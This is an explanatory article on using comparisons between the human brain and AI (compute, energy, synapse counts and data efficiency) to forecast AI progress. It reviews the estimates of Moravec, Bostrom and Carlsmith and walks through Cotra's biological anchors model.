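# Using brain comparisons on sample efficiency and energy to forecast AI

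## What is compared when AI is measured against the brain?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared machines with the human brain. They consider how much computation the brain performs, how little energy it uses and how little experience it needs to learn. They use the comparison to predict when AI will reach human level, or to judge what it still lacks. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, lists estimates of the brain's processing rate going back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used such estimates in well-known forecasts of when available computers would catch up with the brain. Carlsmith's work also fed into a 2020 model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, known to forecasters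 as "biological anchors", which estimated when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI systems. A newer dispute concerns data, because developers train the best AI systems on far more text than a person could take in over many lifetimes.

Each of these comparisons sets a measurement of living tissue against a specification of a machine. The two are seldom in the same unit, and much of the difficulty starts with converting one to the other.

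### How developers train and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes that pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Engineers call the nodes "neurons", though the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inspiration from biology as loose. The adjustable numbers in the network are called parameters, and most of them are weights, which are the strengths of the connections. Developers rarely publish parameter counts, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts leading models at roughly five trillion parameters.

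In pretraining, the first stage of training, software splits a huge body of text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. A leading developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

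In post-training, developers give the base model worked examples to imitate and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make such answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Patel regards reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data, since developers use computation to find correct answers and then train the model on them. A single practice problem may take hundreds or thousands of attempts. Anyone measuring how much data a model has learned from therefore has to decide whether to include its own attempts.

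Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Brain comparisons need both the total and the rate. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making a model. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the experts' assessment that training compute for the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

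Running a finished model once takes far less computation than training it. In Carlsmith's example, ResNet-152, an older image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The computation used to run models has since become more important. "Reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining.

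Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People do very well by this measure. Patel estimates that a person takes in some 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. For AI models, researchers describe the relationship between data and performance with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's error from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. Error falls as either one grows, but each further reduction requires a larger increase. The formula adds the two effects as separate terms, so a bigger model can reach the same error with less data only up to a point. Extra parameters cannot remove the error caused by having too few examples.

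### The brain in round numbers

Most comparisons start from an estimate that the brain has 86 billion neurons, its signalling cells. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71, and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and found about 67 billion, with a range for the average of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers brain weight, sex, age and laboratory error as reasons for the difference and finds none of them established. Before 2009 the accepted number was 100 billion, which no study seems to support.

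For a forecaster this is a minor problem, a factor of less than two. Synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, matter more, and their number is less certain. They are hard to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain (100 trillion to a quadrillion). Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, uses values up to 30,000 per neuron, the highest from a study of small cubes of cortex that covered just 158 neurons. Nowinski also halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, reasoning that every synapse joins two cells and would otherwise be counted twice. The usual estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 does not include this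 halving.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 15 to 25 according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. That is a fifth of the body's energy use, though the brain is only a fiftieth of the body's weight. Most of that energy is used even at rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who found that concentrated effort raises the brain's energy use only about 5% above rest. At least half of the brain's energy goes to keeping neurons at the voltage from which they can fire.

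The brain's limited energy also keeps its signals sparse. A neuron communicates by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses. Some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but Quanta Magazine puts the average at 4, and Carlsmith, who gives most weight to calculations of how much energy each spike uses, estimates 0.1 to 1. Many earlier estimates of the brain's computation assumed about 100, which alone can raise the result a hundredfold or more.

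Forecasters can compare the compute used to train a model with the total computation a brain performs over many years. They estimate the brain's total by multiplying its rate of computation by time. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. At that rate, a brain would perform the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, which is about 10^9 seconds.

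### Synapses and parameters, spikes and FLOP

A model's parameters are only partly comparable to a brain's synapses. If each parameter counts as one synapse, a model with five trillion parameters is a twentieth the size of a brain with 100 trillion synapses. The two are alike in that neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of a spike at a synapse by a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. But a parameter keeps its value once training ends, and it has the same effect every time the computer uses it. A spike that reaches a synapse triggers the release of chemical messengers only about 20% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. The strength of a synapse also shifts with the recent activity of the two cells it joins, on several timescales, and new synapses grow while old ones die.

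Synapses and parameters also store different amounts of information. One estimate collected by Carlsmith gives a synapse as few as two distinguishable strengths, while another gives it at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 strengths. Computers commonly store a parameter in 8 or 16 bits. A synapse may therefore hold less information than a parameter but do more with it over time, and nobody yet knows how far one difference offsets the other.

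Spikes and FLOP match even less neatly. One spike reaches thousands of synapses, so estimates usually count each arrival at a synapse separately. In the simplest model, each arrival adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith treats this as the low end. The channels that a spike opens in the receiving cell take time to close, and that timing can affect whether several inputs add up to a new spike. Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP for this effect in 2010, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 per arrival to leave a margin.

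A model of the brain also has to compute whether each neuron fires. Simple textbook models need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron to do this, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a cell's membrane, needs about a million. If neurons fire as rarely as Carlsmith assumes, a simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond takes at least a thousand times as much computation as one that computes only when a spike arrives.

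More measurement would help, but it would not settle the choice among these models on its own. Neuroscientists do not know what task most of the brain's circuits perform, so they cannot check which details a model can leave out. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Any FLOP/s figure for the human brain is therefore an estimate of the computing power sufficient to imitate it at some chosen level of detail, rather than a physical property of the brain like its weight or temperature.

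### From a brain fact to a forecast

A brain fact can serve a forecaster as a target, as an existence proof or as a sign of a missing part.

Moravec and Kurzweil used the brain's computing power as a target. They estimated it, extended the growth curve for computers, and read off the year when machines would match it. This method is appealing because it gives a definite date, but it assumes that hardware is what holds AI back. Both men recognised that a fast computer also needs suitable software, and offered further arguments to address this. Machine learning partly addresses the software problem, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. The target can therefore become the computation needed to train something like a brain, rather than to run it, but the forecaster then has to say how much training is enough.

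An existence proof depends less on exact numbers. The brain runs on 20 watts and learns from one lifetime of experience, so some physical system can do the same. Carlsmith compares this to a builder who wants to bridge a river and knows of one old bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, and a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks can replace a given amount of steel, which is roughly the problem of converting synapses into FLOP. In both cases the builder learns how much material is enough, but not how long construction will take. In a discussion of *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author draws the bold conclusion from this kind of reasoning that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could already train a brain-sized model and run about a thousand instances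 of it on about as many graphics chips. On this view, developers have enough hardware but lack knowledge of the algorithms.

The missing-part argument holds that because AI needs far more of some resource than a brain does to reach comparable skill, the brain must contain an ingredient that AI lacks. Patel applies this argument to data, calculating from a published scaling law that no increase in the size of current models would close the gap, which suggests that people are on a different scaling curve. This inference depends on a fair comparison. If the person came to the task with knowledge that the machine had to learn from scratch, part of the gap reflects that prior knowledge, and the two ways of learning may differ less than the raw ratio implies.

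Comparing how people and AI learn to drive can support either an early or a late forecast for human-level AI. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that, even counting sixteen years of everyday experience, this is at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. One forecaster may take the teenager as proof that a far more data-efficient way of learning is possible, and argue that if it runs on the data centres companies already own, a single discovery could bring human-level AI within a few years. Another may take the same 20 hours as a sign that AI is missing something, and argue that human-level AI is probably a long way off, because rich companies with every reason to find the more efficient method have not found it and nobody can predict when a discovery will come. The two forecasters can agree on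 every figure and still disagree about how long the search will take, because the driving figures provide no evidence about that.

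## How did estimates of the brain's computation become dates for human-level AI?

Hans Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, while working on computer vision as a student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his mainframe was far too slow to process even simple stereo images in real time. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in electronic circuits and concluded that a machine would need about 10^12 operations per second to match the brain, a million times what AI researchers had. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build one in about ten years. His 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still suggested human equivalence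 "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded such an effort, and he based his later forecasts on the falling price of ordinary computers instead.

### From the retina to the whole brain

For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec replaced the count of switches with a comparison between the eye and a robot's vision program. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and programmers had already written software that did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the later version of the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images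 a second. That makes 10^9 instructions per second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so:

10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

The last multiplication is the least reliable. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. (Carlsmith gives 10^14 for the 1988 book too, but Moravec's own history gives 10^13.) Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing as the retina, whether per neuron or per unit of volume. The retina also does more than Moravec counted. Neuroscientists have found, for example, that it anticipates the position of moving objects and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

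Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but his estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a brain estimate ten times lower or higher would have implied a third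 or a three-hundredth, either of which could also have seemed plausible.

To turn the estimate into a date, Moravec plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900. That amount had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected the largest supercomputers to pass 10^14 within a decade. However, he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he looked for the date when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s.

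Moravec expected human-level ability to take longer. He described human skills as a landscape that rising computer power floods from the bottom up. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He wrote that at the then-current rate the peaks would be under water within another half century, or by about 2048.

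Moravec based the link from hardware to ability on his reading of AI's history. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI projects stayed at about a million instructions per second because budgets shrank as fast as machines improved, and the field made little progress. When that power began to double every year, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In comments on the paper, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) hosts, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computing power determined the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he wrote, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the few who remained. Moravec's history shows hardware and progress rising together, but it cannot show how much of the progress came from faster machines and how much from researchers'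 ideas for using them.

### Other estimates, other dates

In 1999, according to Carlsmith's survey of the literature, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation by multiplying 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second for each, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he also used estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 from simulations of small parts of the brain, and allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation faithful enough to preserve someone's personality. He forecast human-level AI for 2029.

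In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. He attributed the thousandfold difference to redundancy. Large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal stands out from the noise, and a program could replace the whole group with something that needs less computation. Most of the difference would also disappear if neurons fire as rarely as Carlsmith later assumed.

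The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of 10^14, Bostrom's lower estimate for the brain. Assuming a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach that estimate between 2004 and 2008 and his upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. He expected leading AI laboratories to have comparable machines within another ten years. He thought the software would come from neuroscience, and his "wild guess" was that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He called this a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had not meant it as his overall forecast, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

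Also in 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, a more demanding goal than human-level AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the roadmap's definitions. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Carlsmith reports that the roadmap's estimates of the computation required run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop, most participants seemed to expect the necessary level to lie between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18, and a model that includes the cell's metabolism, at 10^25. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they would reach the second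 level about 35 years after the first.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 report sorted estimates of the brain's computation by method and gave no date for human-level AI. Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts but warns that they may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their fields as a whole.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to model how brain cells signal to each other. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike received, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires requires about the same amount again on standard neuron models. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes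 involved are slow, but he counts it among his largest uncertainties. He expects the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like molecules that drift between cells, to add little computation, since many of them are slow or act on whole groups of cells at once.

The method can go wrong if someone applies it at the wrong level of detail, as Carlsmith shows with a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's useful computation in the same way, or understate it if the useful computation happens in parts smaller than synapses.

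Moravec's functional method takes the computation a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith applies it to the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the classifier would have to be to see as well as a person. If the share is 1% and the classifier has to be 100 times larger, the estimate for the whole brain is between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He admits that these inputs are largely made up, and suggests that it may not even make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex does comparable work.

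The limit method uses the brain's power consumption and the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, to derive a ceiling of about 10^22 operations per second. The communication method estimates how fast signals travel between the brain's parts and compares this with the same measure for computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a result that Carlsmith reports but did not check.

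Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and he gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Later work has treated his central estimate almost as a standard. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts it unchanged, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and warns that this could be off by a factor of ten either way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 to estimate the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks, then raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Because these works rely on Carlsmith's estimate, they share its uncertainty, and their agreement adds no evidence about the brain.

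### Is one neuron a deep network?

David Beniaguev and colleagues posed the most serious challenge to the low estimates, in work that circulated in 2020 and appeared in a journal in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the modeled neuron's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. They reached high accuracy only with a network seven layers deep. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The difficulty therefore seems to come from what these receptors do in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs.

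Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate.

There are good reasons not to read this as the brain's computing power. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves regard the network's size as an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller network that does as well. They also required the network to predict precise voltages and spike times, which the brain may not depend on. Above all, predicting a system can take far more computing than the useful computing the system does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but could not do a supercomputer's work. To get around this objection, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a single living neuron to do something that needs a deep network,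 such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high estimate. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Dario Amodei, another adviser on the report and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued from the shape of dendrites that modelling them adds little computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each branch can only combine its own inputs and pass the result towards the cell body. In Carlsmith's illustration, a simple neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear operation, for 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, it would rise only about elevenfold. But if every branch needs an update each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived,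 a hundred branches per neuron could raise the total about a hundredfold.

Some experiments also suggest that much of the biological detail does no useful computing. About 30 neurons produce the rhythm that drives a crab's stomach muscles, and simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties generate nearly the same rhythm. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. However, one study of living animals found that dendrites produce five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. Spikes use energy, which the brain has little of, so the dendritic spikes probably serve some purpose.

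Carlsmith noticed that experts often differ in where they place the burden of proof. Some start with a simple model and ask for evidence that it omits something important, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that any detail can be left out. Neuroscientists still have not settled this disagreement. Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details an emulation needs as a central unsolved problem, and propose to investigate it in worms, flies and young zebrafish. The answer could differ for AI, which only has to perform the brain's tasks and can ignore any detail that does not help.

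### When the hardware arrived

The hardware forecasts did well. By the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed the 10^13 operations per second estimated in *Mind Children*. In October 2005 Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, which was above Moravec's later estimate and came within Bostrom's own window of 2004 to 2008. Another IBM machine, Roadrunner, passed 10^15 in 2008. Carlsmith gives about 4 × 10^17 for Japan's Fugaku in 2020. By then supercomputers had passed Bostrom's upper figure, within the window he gave for it, and they had passed Kurzweil's 1999 estimate some time earlier.

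Single chips followed about 15 years later. In 2020 a V100 delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000, ten times the speed Moravec had expected at that price by 2020 or 2030. Nvidia's H100 reached roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in 2022. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) finds that the price of computing fell tenfold every five to ten years between about 1970 and 2010. At that pace the V100's performance would cost $1,000 between 2025 and 2030, close to Moravec's 1998 forecast for a $1,000 machine.

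These comparisons somewhat overstate the machines' computing power. Chip makers' highest figures are for low-precision arithmetic, and a processor can only work at full speed if data reaches it fast enough. For simulations of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the connections between chips to be tighter limits than raw speed. Still, an error of a few years is small in an extrapolation over 20 or 30 years.

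Human-level AI did not arrive when computers reached Moravec's figure. Blue Gene/L passed it in 2005, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI then, and in March 2008 he still saw no major one. By 2020, when a single chip could match the figure, programs had beaten the best human players at Go and the language model GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs. Yet the accuracy of image classifiers dropped by 40 to 45% on photographs that researchers had chosen to avoid the usual biases of photo collections. AI has become far more capable since then, but that progress came at least 15 years after the first machine matched Moravec's figure.

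Bostrom also wrongly expected the software to come from neuroscience. He thought backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, scaled poorly beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. Developers now use it to train models with trillions of parameters, and they did not have to wait for neuroscientists to work out how the brain learns.

Cheap brain-scale hardware and powerful AI both came in the 2020s. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Moravec's forecast in a discussion of timelines, and names the steady fall in the price of computing and rough bounds on the brain's computation as two salient pieces of evidence. But the timing supports his forecast less than it seems to. Serious estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000, and a forecaster can ask when a supercomputer, a single chip or a $1,000 computer will match each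 one. The resulting dates run from the early 2000s to well beyond 2026, so one of them was likely to fall near any breakthrough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used Moravec's forecasts as a warning against this way of reasoning. Moravec's broader claim, that AI would advance as researchers got more computing power, has held up much better than the idea that something special happens when a computer matches the brain's computation.

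### The cost of training

A brain estimate in FLOP/s is the speed at which a trained human-level AI would have to run, but it isn't enough to determine how much computation training would take. Training consists largely of running the model over and over, so a model that takes more computation to run also takes more to train, but the forecaster still needs to know how many times it has to run.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer in the world in 2005, already exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but it would have needed about 38 years to do that training, even at full speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as GPT-3. AI researchers in 2005 could not have trained such models on any machine that existed then, even if they had known how.

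Moravec recognized that learning would need bigger machines. He imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot sold. If the robot's computer runs at 10^14 operations per second, a year of such training comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, ten times as many as GPT-3's training used but less than a hundredth of the largest runs of 2025. This was a fair guess for 1998, but he did not derive it from the brain, and his dates depended only on the price of the robot's own computer.

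*Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses the brain's computation to estimate how much computation training would take. It starts with Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP for one second of brain activity and assumes that a model uses about 10 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. A model that does a brain-second of work in one run would then have 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. Scaling laws published in 2020 give an estimate of 10^12 to 10^26 training examples for such a model. This range spans a factor of 100 trillion, compared with 10,000 for the brain estimate. Much of the extra spread comes from how often a task provides feedback. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but one learning to carry out a long project may get it only at the end.

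## How does the biological anchors model work?

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model is the best-known estimate of what it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford to. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presented the model as a four-part draft for comment, after Cotra's discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. TAI means transformative AI, which is AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra has in mind a tenfold rise in the economy's growth rate, from about 3% to about 30% a year. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarized the model for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* and called it the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew.

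The model has four inputs. The first, which takes the most work to estimate, is a probability distribution over the compute needed to train a transformative model using 2020 methods and a few years of effort. The other three are forecasts of how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, how fast computing gets cheaper, and how much a developer will spend on a single training run. Multiplying spending by the compute a dollar buys gives the amount of compute a developer could afford in a given year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by then is the probability that the requirement, after algorithmic progress, is below that amount.

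Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the model as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The model estimates when a training run will become affordable, but a developer would still have to carry it out.

Cotra estimated the requirement using six quantities from biology and gave each a weight. The quantities differ by a factor of more than a trillion, mostly because each implies something different about how efficiently a machine learns.

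### One lifetime, times a thousand

The simplest anchor is the computation that a brain performs while its owner grows up. Cotra takes Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed and multiplies it by the time an intelligent person needs to get from birth to peak productivity, about 32 years or 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That was a modest amount of computation even in 2020. In 2019, DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. At Cotra's assumed 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the computation equivalent to a full lifetime of brain activity would have cost $10 million.

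Cotra thinks 10^24 FLOP would be too little and puts the median for this anchor about a thousand times higher, at 10^27. Much of the increase accounts for AI's poor sample efficiency. Even systems that were far from transformative trained on many human lifetimes of data. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, needed about 200.

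Cotra has other reasons for the penalty. A model larger than the brain would need more computation for each second of running and more training data, so one ten times the size would need roughly a hundred times the training compute. Christiano compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the artificial versions tend to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thinks training resembles manufacture more than running. Finally, babies may be born with useful priors, such as a feel for faces, the structure of language or how objects move, which a model would have to learn or researchers would have to build in.

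She calls the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. It is the middle of a very wide distribution with a long tail of higher values.

Cotra makes her last adjustment for economic reasons. If 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least made a great deal of money by trying. She therefore gives almost no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, and reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10^28. It affects the other anchors much less.

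### A brain-sized network and its training data

Three of the six anchors, with about two thirds of the total weight, start from the brain's size instead of its lifetime. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expects engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person processes in one second, or about three tokens for a language model, based on her figures.

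Cotra then estimates the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOP every time the model runs. To match human reading speeds and reaction times, the model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, which is also about how often a synapse receives a spike. Together, these ranges allow 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centres her distribution on 3 × 10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain. She leans towards fewer parameters because smaller models need less data, so researchers would try to use fewer.

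Sample efficiency enters the calculation at the next step. Working largely from scaling laws published in 2020, Cotra estimates the number of training examples as K × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters and K is about 1,700. If the parameters double, the number of examples rises by 74%. This rule comes entirely from experiments on neural networks, although the number of parameters is based on the brain.

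An example can also be long or short. Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience passes before a model learns whether it did well. For predicting text it is about a second, but if a grade comes only at the end of a week-long project, one example takes a week of running. The full formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation per subjective second and H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. Cotra thought that every value of H from one second to several years was plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three anchors of equal width on a logarithmic scale. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium horizon runs from there to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours, and the long horizon from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about one year. (In one place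 the report gives 9 hours as the lower end of the long range, but this does not fit the equal widths or the one-year median.)

For the medium horizon, 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 comes to about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or two per parameter. Each example lasts about 32,000 subjective seconds:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra's own median is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower, presumably because she draws each input, including the exponent, from a range of values rather than using a single central value. Her medians for the short and long horizons are 10^31 and 10^38.

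The medium-horizon median is 30 billion times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. The larger model accounts for a factor of ten, and extra experience accounts for the remaining factor of 3 billion. The network would therefore need about 3 billion human lifetimes of experience to reach a level that a person reaches in one. The same calculation gives a million lifetimes for the short horizon and 10 trillion for the long one. An error in the estimate of the brain's speed would have to be enormous to matter as much as these assumptions about learning.

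### Why learning quickly may take years to train

Cotra's argument for long horizons is about sample efficiency. She thought a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person does. An AI that replaces office workers has to learn each new job, and one that speeds up science has to master ideas absent from its training data. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, learns far more slowly than people do. It applies one fixed rule to all data, while a person can reason about what a new fact implies. Researchers had used it for decades without much improvement in its sample efficiency, and Cotra doubted that they would soon write a better algorithm by hand.

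The alternative is meta-learning, in which a slow training process produces a model with its own, faster way of learning. Cotra believed that evolution had done something like this. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If two versions of a model differ only slightly in how well they learn, finding out which is better may also take months or years of experience. Training an AI to learn from little data could therefore require an enormous amount of data.

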